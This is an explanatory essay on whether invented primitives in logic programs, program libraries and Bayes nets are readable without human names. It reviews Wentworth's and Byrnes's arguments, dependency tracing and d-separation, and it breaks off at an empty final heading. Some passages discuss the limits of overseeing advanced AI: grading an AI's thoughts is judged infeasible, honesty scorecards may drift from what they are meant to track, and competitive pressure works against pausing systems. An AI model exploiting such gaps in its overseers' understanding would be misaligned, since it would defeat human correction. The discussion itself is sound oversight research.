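# Can explicit structure make machine-invented concepts readable when no human word fits them?

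## What a machine-invented primitive is, and what reading one involves

Most machine-learning systems store what they learn as large tables of numbers. A smaller number store it in a formal language, as computer programs, logical rules, or diagrams that show which variable depends on which. The designer of such a system gives it a base vocabulary of symbols whose meanings the designer knows. During learning, the system may add a predicate, function or variable to this vocabulary and reuse it as a building block in later rules or programs. Such an addition is an *invented primitive*. It normally has an arbitrary placeholder name, such as inv1 or f0.

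Researchers who work with rules and programs often cite readability as one reason for doing so. Readability matters to an *overseer*, a person or group who must judge whether a system's model or behavior is acceptable. An overseer can inspect a rule, but a rule with invented primitives contains words that no designer chose, and some may match no concept people already have.

### Predicate invention

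Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning in which the learner receives examples and background facts and returns a set of logical rules. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, use a family tree to show how new symbols arise there. The learner gets examples of who is whose grandparent, and its background facts cover only two relations, mother and father. Without invention it can return this program, in which X, Y and Z stand for any people:

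```
grandparent(X,Z) if mother(X,Y) and mother(Y,Z)
grandparent(X,Z) if mother(X,Y) and father(Y,Z)
grandparent(X,Z) if father(X,Y) and mother(Y,Z)
grandparent(X,Z) if father(X,Y) and father(Y,Z)
```

The program is correct. It has four rules and twelve literals, a literal being one occurrence of a relation with its arguments. A system that supports predicate invention can return a shorter one:

```
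grandparent(X,Z) if inv(X,Y) and inv(Y,Z)
inv(X,Y) if mother(X,Y)
inv(X,Y) if father(X,Y)
```

This version has three rules and seven literals. The symbol inv occurs neither in the examples nor in the background facts. Anyone who knows what "mother" and "father" mean will see that inv covers both and will call it "parent". A reader can also eliminate inv by replacing each of its two occurrences in the first rule with either mother or father. The four possible combinations are the four rules of the longer program. Repeatedly replacing an invented primitive with its definition until only base vocabulary remains is called *unfolding*.

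Cropper and Dumančić cite three difficulties that Stefan Kramer listed in 1995: when to invent a symbol, how to invent it (for instance, with how many arguments), and how to judge whether it is worth keeping. None of the three involves a human reader. In practice, many systems decide largely by size, looking for the program with the fewest rules or literals. The usual justification is that the simplest explanation of the data is the most likely to hold for new cases. Cropper and Dumančić add that this principle is controversial and, taken literally, false. A more practical reason for preferring small programs is that most systems struggle to find large ones.

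Sometimes a system invents a predicate because its rules can only take certain forms. Metagol, one of the systems in the survey, builds rules from templates, and a common template chains exactly two steps. A rule that drops the first two elements of a list fits this template, but to drop three, Metagol has to introduce a new predicate for part of the chain. The predicate exists because the template was too short, which is a poor reason to expect it to represent a concept.

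### Library learning and its compression objective

Library learning is a parallel technique for ordinary functional programs, where the library is the list of functions that a program may call. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns in cycles. In a "wake" phase, it searches for short programs that solve a batch of tasks, each specified by a few examples. In a first "sleep" phase, it finds fragments that several solutions share and adds them to the library as new functions. In a second sleep phase, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need. The network guides the search but is not part of the finished programs.

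Since each cycle starts from the enlarged library, later inventions call earlier ones. On list-processing tasks, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the maximum, and used the maximum to find the nth largest element. It then sorted lists by collecting the largest element, the second largest and so on. The sorting program takes five function calls in the learned library and 32 in the starting vocabulary. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to discover the longer version.

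A fragment earns its place in the library by compression. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, a later system of the same type, write the objective for a single new function f and a corpus of programs Π as

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \Big( |f| + \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} |\mathrm{REWRITE}(\pi)| \Big)$$

The bars stand for size. The first term is the length of the new function's definition, and the sum is the combined length of all the programs after the system has rewritten them to use it. Both terms are necessary. If definitions added nothing to the total, a learner could copy every program whole into the library and call each by a single symbol.

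DreamCoder encodes the same preference with probabilities. Every function in the library has a probability below one, and a program's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of the functions it calls, so each extra call makes the program less likely. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which behaves like a length. A second penalty of the same form applies to the library itself, and the best library minimizes the total.

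*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool called Stitch and gives a small example. Its corpus has three arithmetic programs with the operator written first, so `+ 3 x` means 3 + x. All three contain the pattern "three plus a product", which Stitch turns into a function of two arguments and labels fn0. The counts below treat each operator, number, variable and function name as one symbol and omit the lambda markers that introduce variables.

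| | Before | Symbols | After | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | `+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2)` | 7 | `fn0 (+ 2 4) 2` | 5 |
| Program 2 | `map (λx. + 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x))) xs` | 9 | `map (λx. fn0 4 (+ 3 x)) xs` | 7 |
| Program 3 | `* 2 (+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1)))` | 9 | `* 2 (fn0 x (+ 2 1))` | 7 |
| Definition of fn0 | none | 0 | `+ 3 (* α β)` | 5 |
| Total | | 25 | | 24 |

Each use of fn0 saves two symbols, so three uses save six. The definition takes up five, which leaves the corpus one symbol shorter. If the pattern had occurred only twice, the definition would have added more symbols than it saved, and fn0 would not exist. The savings are far greater on larger corpora. *BABBLE* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) shows three drawing programs that shrink from 208 nodes of program structure to 72, including the library, when one function, f0, is added to draw a regular polygon at a given scale.

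DreamCoder, Stitch and babble share this aim but differ in how they look for fragments. DreamCoder rewrites each solution in a vast number of equivalent ways, looking for common structure. A program that doubles every element of a list and one that subtracts one from every element look quite different, but their roughly 10^14 possible rewritings include a pair that exposes the general operation "apply this function to each element". Stitch searches without rewriting the programs. It starts from an empty pattern, fills it in step by step (`+ 3 ??`, then `+ 3 (* α β)`), tracks where the pattern still matches, and abandons a line of search once the upper bound on its saving falls below the saving from the best pattern so far.

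The third tool, babble, compares fragments in pairs and keeps the most specific pattern that fits both, an operation called anti-unification. For example, 2 + 1 and 3 + 1 yield X + 1. It can also use a list of equations, such as one stating that addition works in either order, to find patterns shared by fragments that are written differently.

The way code is written affects which primitives get invented. The drawing programs that led to f0 contained some steps that scaled a figure by one, which changes nothing. When Cao and colleagues removed these steps, the pictures stayed the same, but a learner that goes by surface form found a different function, a polygon without the scale. The input was shorter than before (196 nodes), but the compressed result was longer (81). Given the equation that any figure equals itself scaled by one, babble recovered f0. So two bodies of code with identical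 behavior can yield different primitives, and an overseer who finds such a primitive learns something about how the code was written as well as what it does.

### Placeholder names, and why brevity is not familiarity

Grand and colleagues observe that tools of this kind generally can't write human-readable names, so they output numbered functions instead. One such function, fn_42, is in effect defined as "a or e or i or o or u". English has the word "vowel" for this, but the search doesn't supply it, because Stitch matches patterns of symbols and doesn't need a word for the result. Some later systems, such as LILO, use a language model to propose names afterwards. The functions in babble's published illustrations have readable names such as "ngon" and "dial", but Cao and colleagues chose these themselves "for clarity".

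The objective has no term for whether anyone would recognize the result. The corpus in the table also contains "add three", a familiar function that could be chosen instead of fn0. It occurs four times, saves one symbol at each place and takes three to define, so the total again comes to 24. The two candidates therefore tie on a plain count, even though "add three" is familiar and nobody has a word for fn0, "three plus the product of two numbers", clear as it is. Bowers and colleagues present fn0 as the optimal choice. Their rule of thumb, the size of the pattern times the number of places where it fits, does favor fn0, which has three shared symbols in three places, against two in four for "add three".

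A compression objective can also disfavor the function a person would want. Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, discuss a program that draws a large hexagon. DreamCoder's method could extract from it a function that draws polygons with any number of sides, each three units long. A programmer would probably make the side length adjustable too, but Wong and colleagues point out that this more general function may compress the solved tasks less well, in which case the objective disfavors it.

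DreamCoder built up inner products, vector sums and a general inverse-square law from 60 physical laws and identities. It also recovered much of the standard toolkit of functional programming from twenty beginners' programming tasks. Ellis and colleagues call such layered libraries "naturally interpretable" because each layer consists of code that refers to earlier layers. But Grand and colleagues, who include DreamCoder co-author Joshua Tenenbaum, write that DreamCoder's libraries are "not necessarily interpretable" and that deciphering them takes both domain expertise and a knowledge of lambda calculus.

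The rediscoveries are impressive, but they came from material that humans had already arranged around their own concepts. The physics tasks were taken from exam "cheat sheets", and the programming tasks resembled those of an introductory course. A compressor that finds the shared parts of such material will tend to find those concepts again. Cao and colleagues think their drawing data was also generated from human-designed functions, such as "scaled polygon". These rediscoveries are therefore weak evidence about what a system would invent in a domain that people have not organized. None of these judgments is based on a test with readers. Cao and colleagues leave such studies to future work, and the existing experiments concern other systems.

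### Defined and latent primitives

The inventions so far are all *defined primitives*, meaning each has an explicit definition that a reader can trace back to the base vocabulary. The mother and father facts fully determine which pairs satisfy inv.

Unfolding cannot eliminate a recursive primitive. Cropper and Dumančić show a program that finds a repeated element in a list by sorting the list and passing it to an auxiliary predicate f1, which checks neighboring elements. One of the rules for f1 calls f1 again on the rest of the list, so replacing f1 with its definition always leaves another f1 to replace. The primitive still counts as defined, because its rules use only base vocabulary and f1 itself, and anyone can run it. But a reader has to understand the recursion to understand f1.

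A *latent primitive* has no definition in the base vocabulary. The learner fits it to data. The standard case is a hidden node in a graphical model, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows come with probabilities. Suppose a clinic records four yes-or-no symptoms for every patient, and the four tend to occur together. Giving the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations directly takes 15 numbers, because the probabilities sum to one and the last follows from the rest. A learner can instead add a fifth variable H, which nobody recorded, with an arrow from H to each symptom. Nine numbers then suffice: one for how often H is "on", and two for each symptom, its probability when H is on and when H is off. A preference for shorter descriptions can therefore lead a learner to add a hidden node, much as it leads one to add inv.

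Unlike inv, H has no rule stating when it holds, so a reader can see everything H connects to but cannot unfold it. One can calculate from a patient's symptoms how probable it is that H is on, but this usually leaves some doubt, whereas the fact mother(X,Y) establishes inv(X,Y) with certainty. H might correspond to an infection, a season, or a nurse's habit of ticking all four boxes. The labels "on" and "off" are also arbitrary, because swapping the two states and their associated numbers leaves the model's predictions about symptoms unchanged.

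### What an overseer may ask of a component

"Readable" can mean two things that are easily confused. *Syntactic readability* means that a reader can see what a component consists of, what uses it and what it computes. *Semantic grounding* means that the reader knows what the component stands for, either in the world or among their own concepts. If we rename "mother" to p and "father" to q throughout the short grandparent program, it gives the same answers (with the labels changed), every connection in it is still visible, and inv still covers p and q. But the reader can no longer recognize inv as "parent", because that depended on already knowing the words "mother" and "father".

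An overseer who meets an unfamiliar component can put at least five questions to it. They come out differently for the two examples.

| Question | inv in the grandparent program | H in the clinic model |
|---|---|---|
| What are its parts? | mother and father, joined by "or" | none; only fitted probabilities |
| What uses it? | the grandparent rule, twice | each of the four symptoms |
| What does it output? | true or false for any pair of people | a probability for any set of symptoms |
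| What does it stand for? | "parent", to a reader who knows the base vocabulary | unknown; several readings fit |
| Is its use acceptable? | depends on the purpose | depends on the purpose, and on what H is |

The first two require *dependency tracing*, following the links from a component to everything it relies on or influences. The third requires an *isolated test*, in which the overseer runs the component alone on chosen inputs and inspects the outputs. Explicit structure helps with all three, although H's parts are numbers.

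Whether a use is acceptable may depend on grounding, that is, on what a component stands for. Suppose a hospital uses the grandparent program to decide who may visit a child. Somebody there ought to ask whether the mother and father records include adoptive parents. The answer depends on how people filled in the records, and the program's rules don't contain it. Some judgments need only tracing. If the policy forbids any use of the father records, tracing is enough to show that inv breaks it, whatever inv is called.

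### The dispute

The hard case is a primitive that matches no concept people already have, in a system that an overseer has to judge. People disagree about whether seeing the definitions and connections of such primitives leaves the overseer better off than facing a neural network, whose internal units are also visible, connected and nameless. Some hold that an unlabeled primitive is as opaque as a neuron, because a reader can't learn anything from a symbol that stands for nothing they know. Others hold that explicit structure helps even without names, since an overseer can still trace, unfold and test a component and can settle many practical questions that way. A third view is that the lack of a name is temporary, because people or machines can supply a label later, or readers can learn the new concept as they learned other technical terms.

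## The view that an unlabeled primitive is as opaque as a neuron

The clearest case for this view is John Wentworth's short post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers discuss AI safety. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the common belief that neural networks are not easy to interpret but models built from logic, probability or causal diagrams are. He thinks much of the apparent readability of such models comes from the English words that label their parts.

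### The sprinkler network without its labels

His example is a diagram of the kind found in the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causal reasoning. It has five variables. The season (S) affects both the chance that someone runs the sprinkler (K) and the chance of rain (R). Either of these can make the sidewalk wet (W), and a wet sidewalk is slippery (L). As a formula, the diagram says that

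$$P(S,K,R,W,L) = P(S)\,P(K\mid S)\,P(R\mid S)\,P(W\mid K,R)\,P(L\mid W)$$

Each factor is the probability of one variable given the variables whose arrows point to it.

The model supports inferences that people find natural. Suppose in the current season the sprinkler runs with probability 0.5, rain falls independently with probability 0.4, and the sidewalk is wet exactly when at least one has happened. The chance of a wet sidewalk is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Someone who sees a wet sidewalk should raise the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, they should return to 0.4, because the sprinkler already explains the water.

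Wentworth replaces every label with a random string. He also points out that the same mathematics could describe a different system, such as his own sleep. The strings below are arbitrary.

| Original label | Random string | Label in the sleep model |
|---|---|---|
| season | vq7 | season |
| sprinkler | k2x | room temperature |
| rain | mmz | exercise |
| wet sidewalk | t9b | sleep quality |
| slippery sidewalk | o4r | productivity the next day |

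Observing t9b still raises the probability of mmz from 40 to 57 percent, and observing k2x as well brings it back to 40. A reader can check these calculations but has no opinion on whether the model is any good. A model of sleep would have different probabilities from a model of sidewalks, though, so someone who knew both subjects might use the numbers to tell them apart. Philosophers have long asked how far this kind of structure can determine what a symbol refers to, but Wentworth doesn't discuss the question.

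The change matters to an overseer who has to justify a judgment to other people. With the original labels, the overseer can say that the sidewalk is wet because it rained, as it often does in spring, and anyone who knows about weather can assess the claim. Without them, the overseer can say only that t9b is on because mmz is on, which happens more often when vq7 has a certain value. Other people can confirm that the model contains these links, but they can't check the links against anything outside the model.

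Wentworth compares this with research on neural networks, where a typical success would be finding a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees. He thinks single neurons are probably the wrong thing to look at, but his argument holds either way. The equivalent task for a diagram is to take one node, ignore its label and find out what in the world it tracks. He considers the two tasks basically identical and thinks we are no better at one than at the other.

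He also thinks labels can do harm. The word "tree" on a node is no evidence that the node responds to trees. In the clinic model, somebody could label the hidden node H "infection", and the model would make the same predictions even if H actually tracked the nurse's habit of ticking all four boxes. Wentworth even suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because its units have numbers instead of names, which at least makes it obvious that nobody knows what they mean.

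### The argument in steps

Wentworth doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's computations do not depend on the names of its variables.
2. A reader's sense of understanding the model does depend on those names, and it disappears when random strings replace them.
3. So the understanding came from the names and not from the structure (from 1 and 2).
4. To interpret a component is to find out what it corresponds to in the world and to check that the correspondence is reliable.
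5. If a learner has invented a component, the component's structure does not tell a reader what it corresponds to. *(This premise assumes a latent primitive.)*
6. The reader must therefore work out the correspondence from the component's behavior, which is the same task for a node as for a neuron.
7. So an unlabeled node is no easier to interpret than a neuron (from 4, 5 and 6).

Premise 5 is true of the hidden node H, whose links fit several readings, but not of inv, which readers can easily recognize as "parent" because it is defined in terms of "mother" and "father". Wentworth's relabeling hides this difference because it removes every name, including those of the observed variables. Overseers rarely face that situation, since data normally come with labels. One commenter under the post objected that removing the labels turns a model of a known process into a model of an unknown one.

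A definition doesn't make every primitive readable. If the base vocabulary consists of the brightness of individual pixels, a primitive may unfold into thousands of comparisons between pixels, and a reader who understands each one may still not see that together they pick out trees. A neuron also has a definition of this kind. In an ordinary image-recognition network, each neuron computes a fixed formula from the neurons below it, and one can substitute formula into formula until only pixels remain. Both inv and a neuron therefore have definitions in known terms, but they differ because the definition of inv is two lines long and uses words that people understand. For defined primitives, then, premise 5 fails when the definition is short and its terms are meaningful, and becomes more plausible as definitions grow longer or their terms become less familiar.

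Premise 4 has drawn more criticism because it makes interpretation depend entirely on semantic grounding and leaves out syntactic readability. Several commenters wanted both to count. One described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter, and the commenter took this to show that a detector can be unreliable and still interpretable. Wentworth replied that he would call the detector *not* interpretable, because interpreting it as a tree detector is wrong and people who relied on that interpretation would get hurt.

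The conclusion depends heavily on how "interpretable" is defined. Wentworth is right that "tree detector" is a bad description of the code, but the overseer learned this by reading the code, before anyone used it in winter, and also knows a better description. If "interpretable" excludes this knowledge, the argument can establish that a nameless node and a neuron are equally hard to match with things in the world, but not that an overseer is equally helpless with both. Researchers in probabilistic programming, who write statistical models as computer programs, make this point.

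In the comments, Wentworth accepts that his definition makes large programs written by humans uninterpretable for the same reasons, a claim he admits "sounds a bit troll-y". Variables in real software stop matching their names, and he thinks many common bugs are of this type. A field called "age", for instance, might hold a customer's age on the day they registered, because nobody wrote the code to update it. He adds that the problem is much more severe in machine-generated systems than in human-written ones of the same size. This is reasonable, but it makes interpretability a matter of degree, and one commenter objected that Wentworth could then no longer claim that deep learning is on a par with the alternatives.

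### A world-model that nobody wrote

Wentworth's diagram has five nodes, but Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asks what happens when the unlabeled structure contains most of what an intelligent system knows. He studies brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that would work on the same principles as the human brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), he argues that more than 90 percent of the human brain "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs start out no more useful than chance and become useful only through learning during the individual's life. The learning algorithm and the large-scale wiring are innate, and programmers would write their equivalents in such an AI.

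They would not write what the system learns. Its world-model, its store of knowledge about how things work, would be one or more huge data structures full of unlabeled information. Byrnes's examples of what it might contain include the fact that tires are usually black (with a list of exceptions), the fact that a certain inequality is worth trying on a type of math problem that nobody can describe, and whatever rules of thumb Martin Luther King Jr. used to compose a speech. He concludes that people won't be able to interpret this information, because humans never put it in.

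This inference is too quick, because no human put inv into the grandparent program either, and most readers will understand it within seconds. The examples are better support than the stated reason. The fact about tires would be easy to read once somebody had found it, but the type of mathematics problem has no description in any human vocabulary, so a reader might not recognize anything in even a correct definition.

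Byrnes also needs more from a reading than Wentworth does, because he wants programmers to be able to give an AI a goal such as curing Alzheimer's disease. Their code would have to refer to the AI's own concept of Alzheimer's, which is at best somewhere among the unlabeled entries and may not exist yet when training begins. Tracing what an entry depends on doesn't solve this problem, because the programmer has to start from a familiar concept and find the entry that stands for it, while an overseer usually starts from an entry and asks what it means.

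Byrnes allows that people might come to understand any given entry with enough time, but he lists four obstacles. Some entries may be impossible for anyone to understand, like the thousands of hard-to-describe habits that a charismatic salesperson has picked up. If a single entry takes careful study, nobody will get through millions of them. The system would also keep learning while it ran, so its overseers would have to stop it repeatedly to analyze what had changed. And a firm that kept stopping its system would lose to a careless competitor running 100,000 systems at full speed. Only the first obstacle concerns whether an unlabeled concept is opaque in itself. The other three would remain even if an expert could fully explain any entry after a day's work.

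In a later post of the series, Byrnes considers whether a person could supervise such an AI by grading its thoughts. In his account of the brain, the hypothalamus and brainstem form a "Steering Subsystem" that sends reward signals to the parts that learn, and the proposal would put a human in its place. He thinks speed alone rules this out. An AI running at the speed of a human brain might have ten thoughts a second, and he expects real ones to run 10 to 100 times faster. The human would also have to understand the thoughts, which are patterns of activity in the unlabeled world-model and involve new concepts that the AI has invented. Byrnes compares this to getting a dump of all the connections in the brain of Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian chess champion, during a game, and having to judge from it how he is doing.

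The comparison works because the dump leaves nothing out. Given time, an overseer could trace any dependency in it, but would still not know whether Carlsen was winning. However, the dump describes a latent structure, in which a neuron has no short definition in terms of pieces and squares. The overseer would be better off if Carlsen's skill were a program whose invented predicates could be expanded into statements about which piece attacks which. But nobody has shown how to put a skill like his into that form, as Byrnes would presumably reply.

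A reader's comment on the post raised a different objection, that Carlsen's own Steering Subsystem doesn't understand chess either, yet on Byrnes's account it supervises him. It relies on Thought Assessors, Byrnes's term for components that learn to turn a thought into predictions the Steering Subsystem can use. The reader suggested that human supervisors could likewise train assessors to predict things people understand, such as the future climate and everything else humans need to stay alive. The reader didn't think this was a great plan, because a complete list of such things might be too hard to write.

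Byrnes agreed that he had overlooked this and revised the passage in March 2026. In the new version, he considers a scorecard on which assessors rate each thought for qualities such as honesty and rule-following. He still sees no job for a human grader, since everybody knows that honesty is good and software can do the grading.

With the scorecard, the overseer does not have to read the AI's private concepts, but the scorecard introduces labels of its own. Someone has to show that the score marked "honesty" tracks honesty, and that it still does once the AI thinks in concepts it did not have when people trained the assessor. This is the same problem as with the node marked "tree", although a scorecard with a dozen entries has far fewer labels to check than a world-model with millions.

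### The strong and the moderate claim

Wentworth and Byrnes are often cited for the same view, but it has a strong and a moderate version. The strong version is that explicit structure adds nothing, while the moderate one is that structure helps, but far too little to make a powerful system safe to rely on.

Wentworth makes the strong claim in both the title and the text. The best argument for it is that a formal language guarantees very little. An ordinary neural network is a diagram of nodes and arrows without loops, so it is technically a graphical model. In the comments, Wentworth also insists on comparing systems that can solve the same problems. Logic can express anything deep learning can, if only by encoding a neural network, but the encoded rules are then as hard to read as the network. Textbook examples are tidy because a human designed them, and nobody can design by hand a system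 that matches deep learning. A machine has to generate the structure, so it no longer comes with labels automatically.

One commenter pointed out to Wentworth that designers can optimize each part of a system for a local job that people understand, or optimize the whole system end to end for performance. Wentworth agreed that such distinctions make a probabilistic model "quantitatively more interpretable" for the same system, but he maintained that most of the work for both kinds of model is connecting internal components to the world, so the central problem is basically the same.

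Wentworth makes a larger concession to a commenter who argued that structure limits how a system can think. He says that if researchers took a neural network apart and found it running a known algorithm for probabilistic inference on some enormous diagram, that would be a huge amount of progress, even if the diagram itself remained unreadable. Anyone who builds the system as a diagram knows this much from the start. He calls this a decent argument and says that he at least partially buys it. He has therefore given up the strong claim about whole systems, but he keeps it for the narrower question of what an individual node stands for.

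Byrnes holds the moderate claim. In a later review of Wentworth's post, which appears to be by Byrnes, the reviewer calls the central point true and important but the title too strong. The reviewer considers a problem that takes N unlabeled parameters with deep learning and a smaller number, M, with probabilistic programming. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, it may still be easier in some literal sense, but nobody can interpret either. The reviewer suggests a more modest title, along the lines that systems based on logic and probability can be inscrutable messes too.

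A reply to the review questions whether M would be much smaller, because its writer expects flexible probabilistic programs to need about as many parameters as deep learning. The writer thinks large reductions are possible only when people already understand a process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are too noisy to support more than a simple model. If this is right, it strengthens the case against structure, because the reductions would mostly come in domains where people already have the concepts. However, the reply offers no measurements, which are needed to determine how the advantage changes with size.

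Elsewhere Byrnes acknowledges that known structure helps. He prefers an AI whose learning algorithm people have written to one that an evolution-like search has produced from nothing, partly because it would be more legible. In the human-written AI, the world-model is a black box, but programmers know where it is and which other part assigns value to outcomes. The AI produced by search is a single, bigger black box, and people would be lucky even to find the world-model in it. He accepts that small program-like models, such as one that recognizes handwritten characters, have an understandable structure, but he worries about a model of the whole world that might be a billion times more complicated. In his post on learning from scratch, he dismisses as a "red herring" the question of whether a brain-like AI would be easier to read than a large language model, because his four obstacles would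 have to be dealt with in either case.

Refuting the two claims takes different evidence. If one experiment showed that people judge a nameless primitive better with its definition than without it, that would count heavily against the strong claim. It would not refute the moderate claim, because Byrnes already expects such results for small systems. Supplying names might not refute the moderate claim either. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a gap of 1,000 units between present understanding and what would justify trusting a large model with critical decisions. The commenter estimated that turning a neural network into a somewhat smaller diagram, with a correct label on every node, would close one to five of those units. The figures are guesses, but they show how someone can reject Wentworth's title and still share nearly all of his pessimism.

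Others are pessimistic for reasons that have little to do with labels. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, suggests that the difficulty comes from the domain a network has learned rather than from its matrices, in which case another format would have the same difficulty. *Insofar as you’ve missed reality’s ontology* describes a dilemma in pushing deep learning toward symbolic programs. A gentle push leaves the result almost as messy as before, while a hard one cripples the system by removing the flexibility that made deep learning work. It allows that careful tuning might find a usable setting in between.

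## The view that explicit structure helps without names

Several people who build the type of model Wentworth criticized replied to him. One, who works on probabilistic programming, agrees that machine-written programs tend to have uninformative variable names. But the commenter distinguishes "naming interpretability" from "structural interpretability", which is close to syntactic readability. The commenter thinks most such programs are structurally interpretable, because designers choose the space of programs the learner searches and include parts whose functions people understand.

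One of the commenter's examples is a 2019 system by Saad and colleagues that writes small programs to describe a time series, such as a shop's monthly sales. The programs combine a few types of building block, including blocks for repeating patterns, straight-line trends and sudden changes. To check whether the sales are seasonal, a reader can look for the repeating block, whatever the program's variables are called. This works because the blocks belong to the base vocabulary. The example is good evidence for defined primitives that rest on well-chosen terms, but has little bearing on latent primitives.

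Other replies in defense of explicit structure don't depend on familiar building blocks. An explicit model keeps its claims about the world separate from the procedure that draws conclusions from them, and its links limit which parts can influence which.

### Keeping the model apart from the inference

Readers of Wentworth's relabeled sprinkler network can still check its arithmetic. If the arithmetic is right but a conclusion is wrong, the fault must lie in the stored probabilities or the arrows. A neural network trained to go straight from observations to answers might give the same answers, but it has no separate table of probabilities, so an overseer who found a bad answer couldn't tell whether the stored information or the inference was wrong.

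The inference algorithm is also the same for every model of this type, so people need to check it only once. The commenter who won Wentworth's larger concession built on this, arguing that nearly any structure that limits how an AI thinks is useful because it leaves less room for dangerous computations and less for people to inspect. The commenter argued that neural networks do worst by this standard.

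Wentworth partly agreed, but he noted that a neural network and a Bayes net (the usual name for a diagram like the sprinkler network) are both circuits in which each part responds only to its local inputs. The diagram's advantage appears only when one compares the neural network with the diagram and its inference algorithm together. He is right about that, but it weakens the argument only slightly, because an overseer of such a system would get both the diagram and the algorithm.

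Another commenter concluded that if a system does most of its work by inference and planning, its stored model can be much smaller than a neural network with the same performance, and its concepts can be simpler. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page, and a program that searches ahead can derive a great deal from them, while a network that picks moves without searching has to store its judgments about positions. The commenter also noted that inference takes time. Developers may train a fast network to imitate the slow procedure, and that network would mix beliefs and procedure again. One participant in the exchange was unsure whether the advantage is large enough to matter.

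### Dependency tracing as an algorithm

An overseer can compute the limits on influence mechanically. Treat a library of functions as a graph with one node per function, and draw an arrow from each function to every function whose definition mentions it. To find what a suspect function may influence:

1. Put the suspect on a to-do list and mark it as reached.
2. Take any function off the list, look up every function that mentions it, and mark and list those not yet reached.
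3. Repeat until the list is empty.

The suspect function can influence only the functions that this search reaches. Computer scientists call this forward reachability. Backward reachability follows the arrows in the other direction, from an output to everything it depends on. Neither search crosses any arrow more than once, so a computer can quickly search even a library with millions of functions.

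The following library has eight functions with placeholder names. Its base vocabulary is arithmetic, and people outside the library use only the outputs f5, f6 and f7.

```
f0(x)   = x + 3
f1(x)   = 2 * x
f2(x,y) = f0(x) * y
f3(x)   = f1(f1(x))
f4(x,y) = f2(x,y) + f3(y)
f5(x,y) = f4(x,y) - f2(x,y)
f6(x)   = f3(x) + f1(x)
f7(x,y) = f4(x,y) + f0(x)
```

Suppose an overseer suspects a fault in f2. Both f4 and f5 mention f2, and both f5 and f7 mention f4. Nothing mentions f5 or f7, so the search ends there. It never reaches f6, so no fault in f2 can change f6, and people can keep using f6 during the investigation. The overseer has learned this without knowing what any of the eight functions are for.

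| Suspect | Functions it may influence | Outputs it cannot affect |
|---|---|---|
| f0 | f2, f4, f5, f7 | f6 |
| f1 | f3, f4, f5, f6, f7 | none |
| f2 | f4, f5, f7 | f6 |
| f3 | f4, f5, f6, f7 | none |
| f4 | f5, f7 | f6 |

The backward search shows how much someone has to read before approving an output. For f6 it is three definitions (f6, f3 and f1), and for f7 it is six.

Program slicing, which the computer scientist Mark Weiser introduced in 1981, applies the same idea to single statements. The slice for a variable at a given line consists of every statement that could affect the variable's value there, whether through an assignment or a condition. After `if t > 0 then m = 1`, the value of m depends on t, although m never receives t's value. A tool that ignored conditions would wrongly rule out t as an influence on m.

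A trace can be no more accurate than its graph. In a purely functional language, one function can affect another only through the value it returns, so the definitions show every route. In ordinary software, functions can also affect each other by writing to the same file or sharing a global variable, and the tracer has to add those links.

The same search is of little use on an ordinary neural network. In a fully connected layer, each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so a forward search from almost any unit reaches every output. The search works better on the eight functions because most of the possible links between them are missing. The benefit comes from this sparsity, which a neural network with most of its connections removed would also have and a library in which every function called every other would lack. Symbolic notation helps only because it makes sparse connections easier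 to achieve and to see.

### Tracing in a graphical model

Reachability is not enough for a Bayes net, because we can also reason against the direction of the arrows. Rain makes the sidewalk wet, so a wet sidewalk is evidence of rain. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl and his collaborators developed a test for this called d-separation, which determines whether learning the value of one variable, Y, can change what we believe about another, X, when we already know the values of a set of variables Z.

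The test looks at every path between X and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows at first. The set Z blocks a path if the path contains either of these patterns:

- a chain (a → b → c) or a fork (a ← b → c) whose middle variable b is in Z;
- a collider (a → b ← c) where neither b nor anything downstream of b is in Z.

If Z blocks every path, X and Y are d-separated, and for any probabilities in the model

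$$P(X \mid Y, Z) = P(X \mid Z)$$

The relabeled sprinkler network has five arrows: vq7 → k2x, vq7 → mmz, k2x → t9b, mmz → t9b and t9b → o4r. Suppose we know vq7 and want to know whether k2x carries any additional information about mmz. Two paths connect them. The first is the fork k2x ← vq7 → mmz, which is blocked because we know vq7. The second is the collider k2x → t9b ← mmz, which is blocked because we know neither t9b nor o4r, which is downstream of it. Since both paths are blocked, k2x carries no additional information about mmz once we know vq7.

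If we also learn t9b, the collider no longer blocks the path. This is why observing k2x brought the probability of mmz back from 57 to 40 percent in the earlier calculation. Learning o4r instead would also open the path.

A reader can also test such a result against data. If a table of records uses the same random strings as column headings, the reader can check whether k2x and mmz vary independently for each value of vq7. If they don't, the model has a missing or misplaced arrow. This check still works after Wentworth's relabeling, so an unlabeled model keeps some connection to the world. But the check requires recorded variables. The hidden node H in the clinic model has no column, so the reader can test it only through what it implies about the four symptoms.

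### What tracing cannot settle

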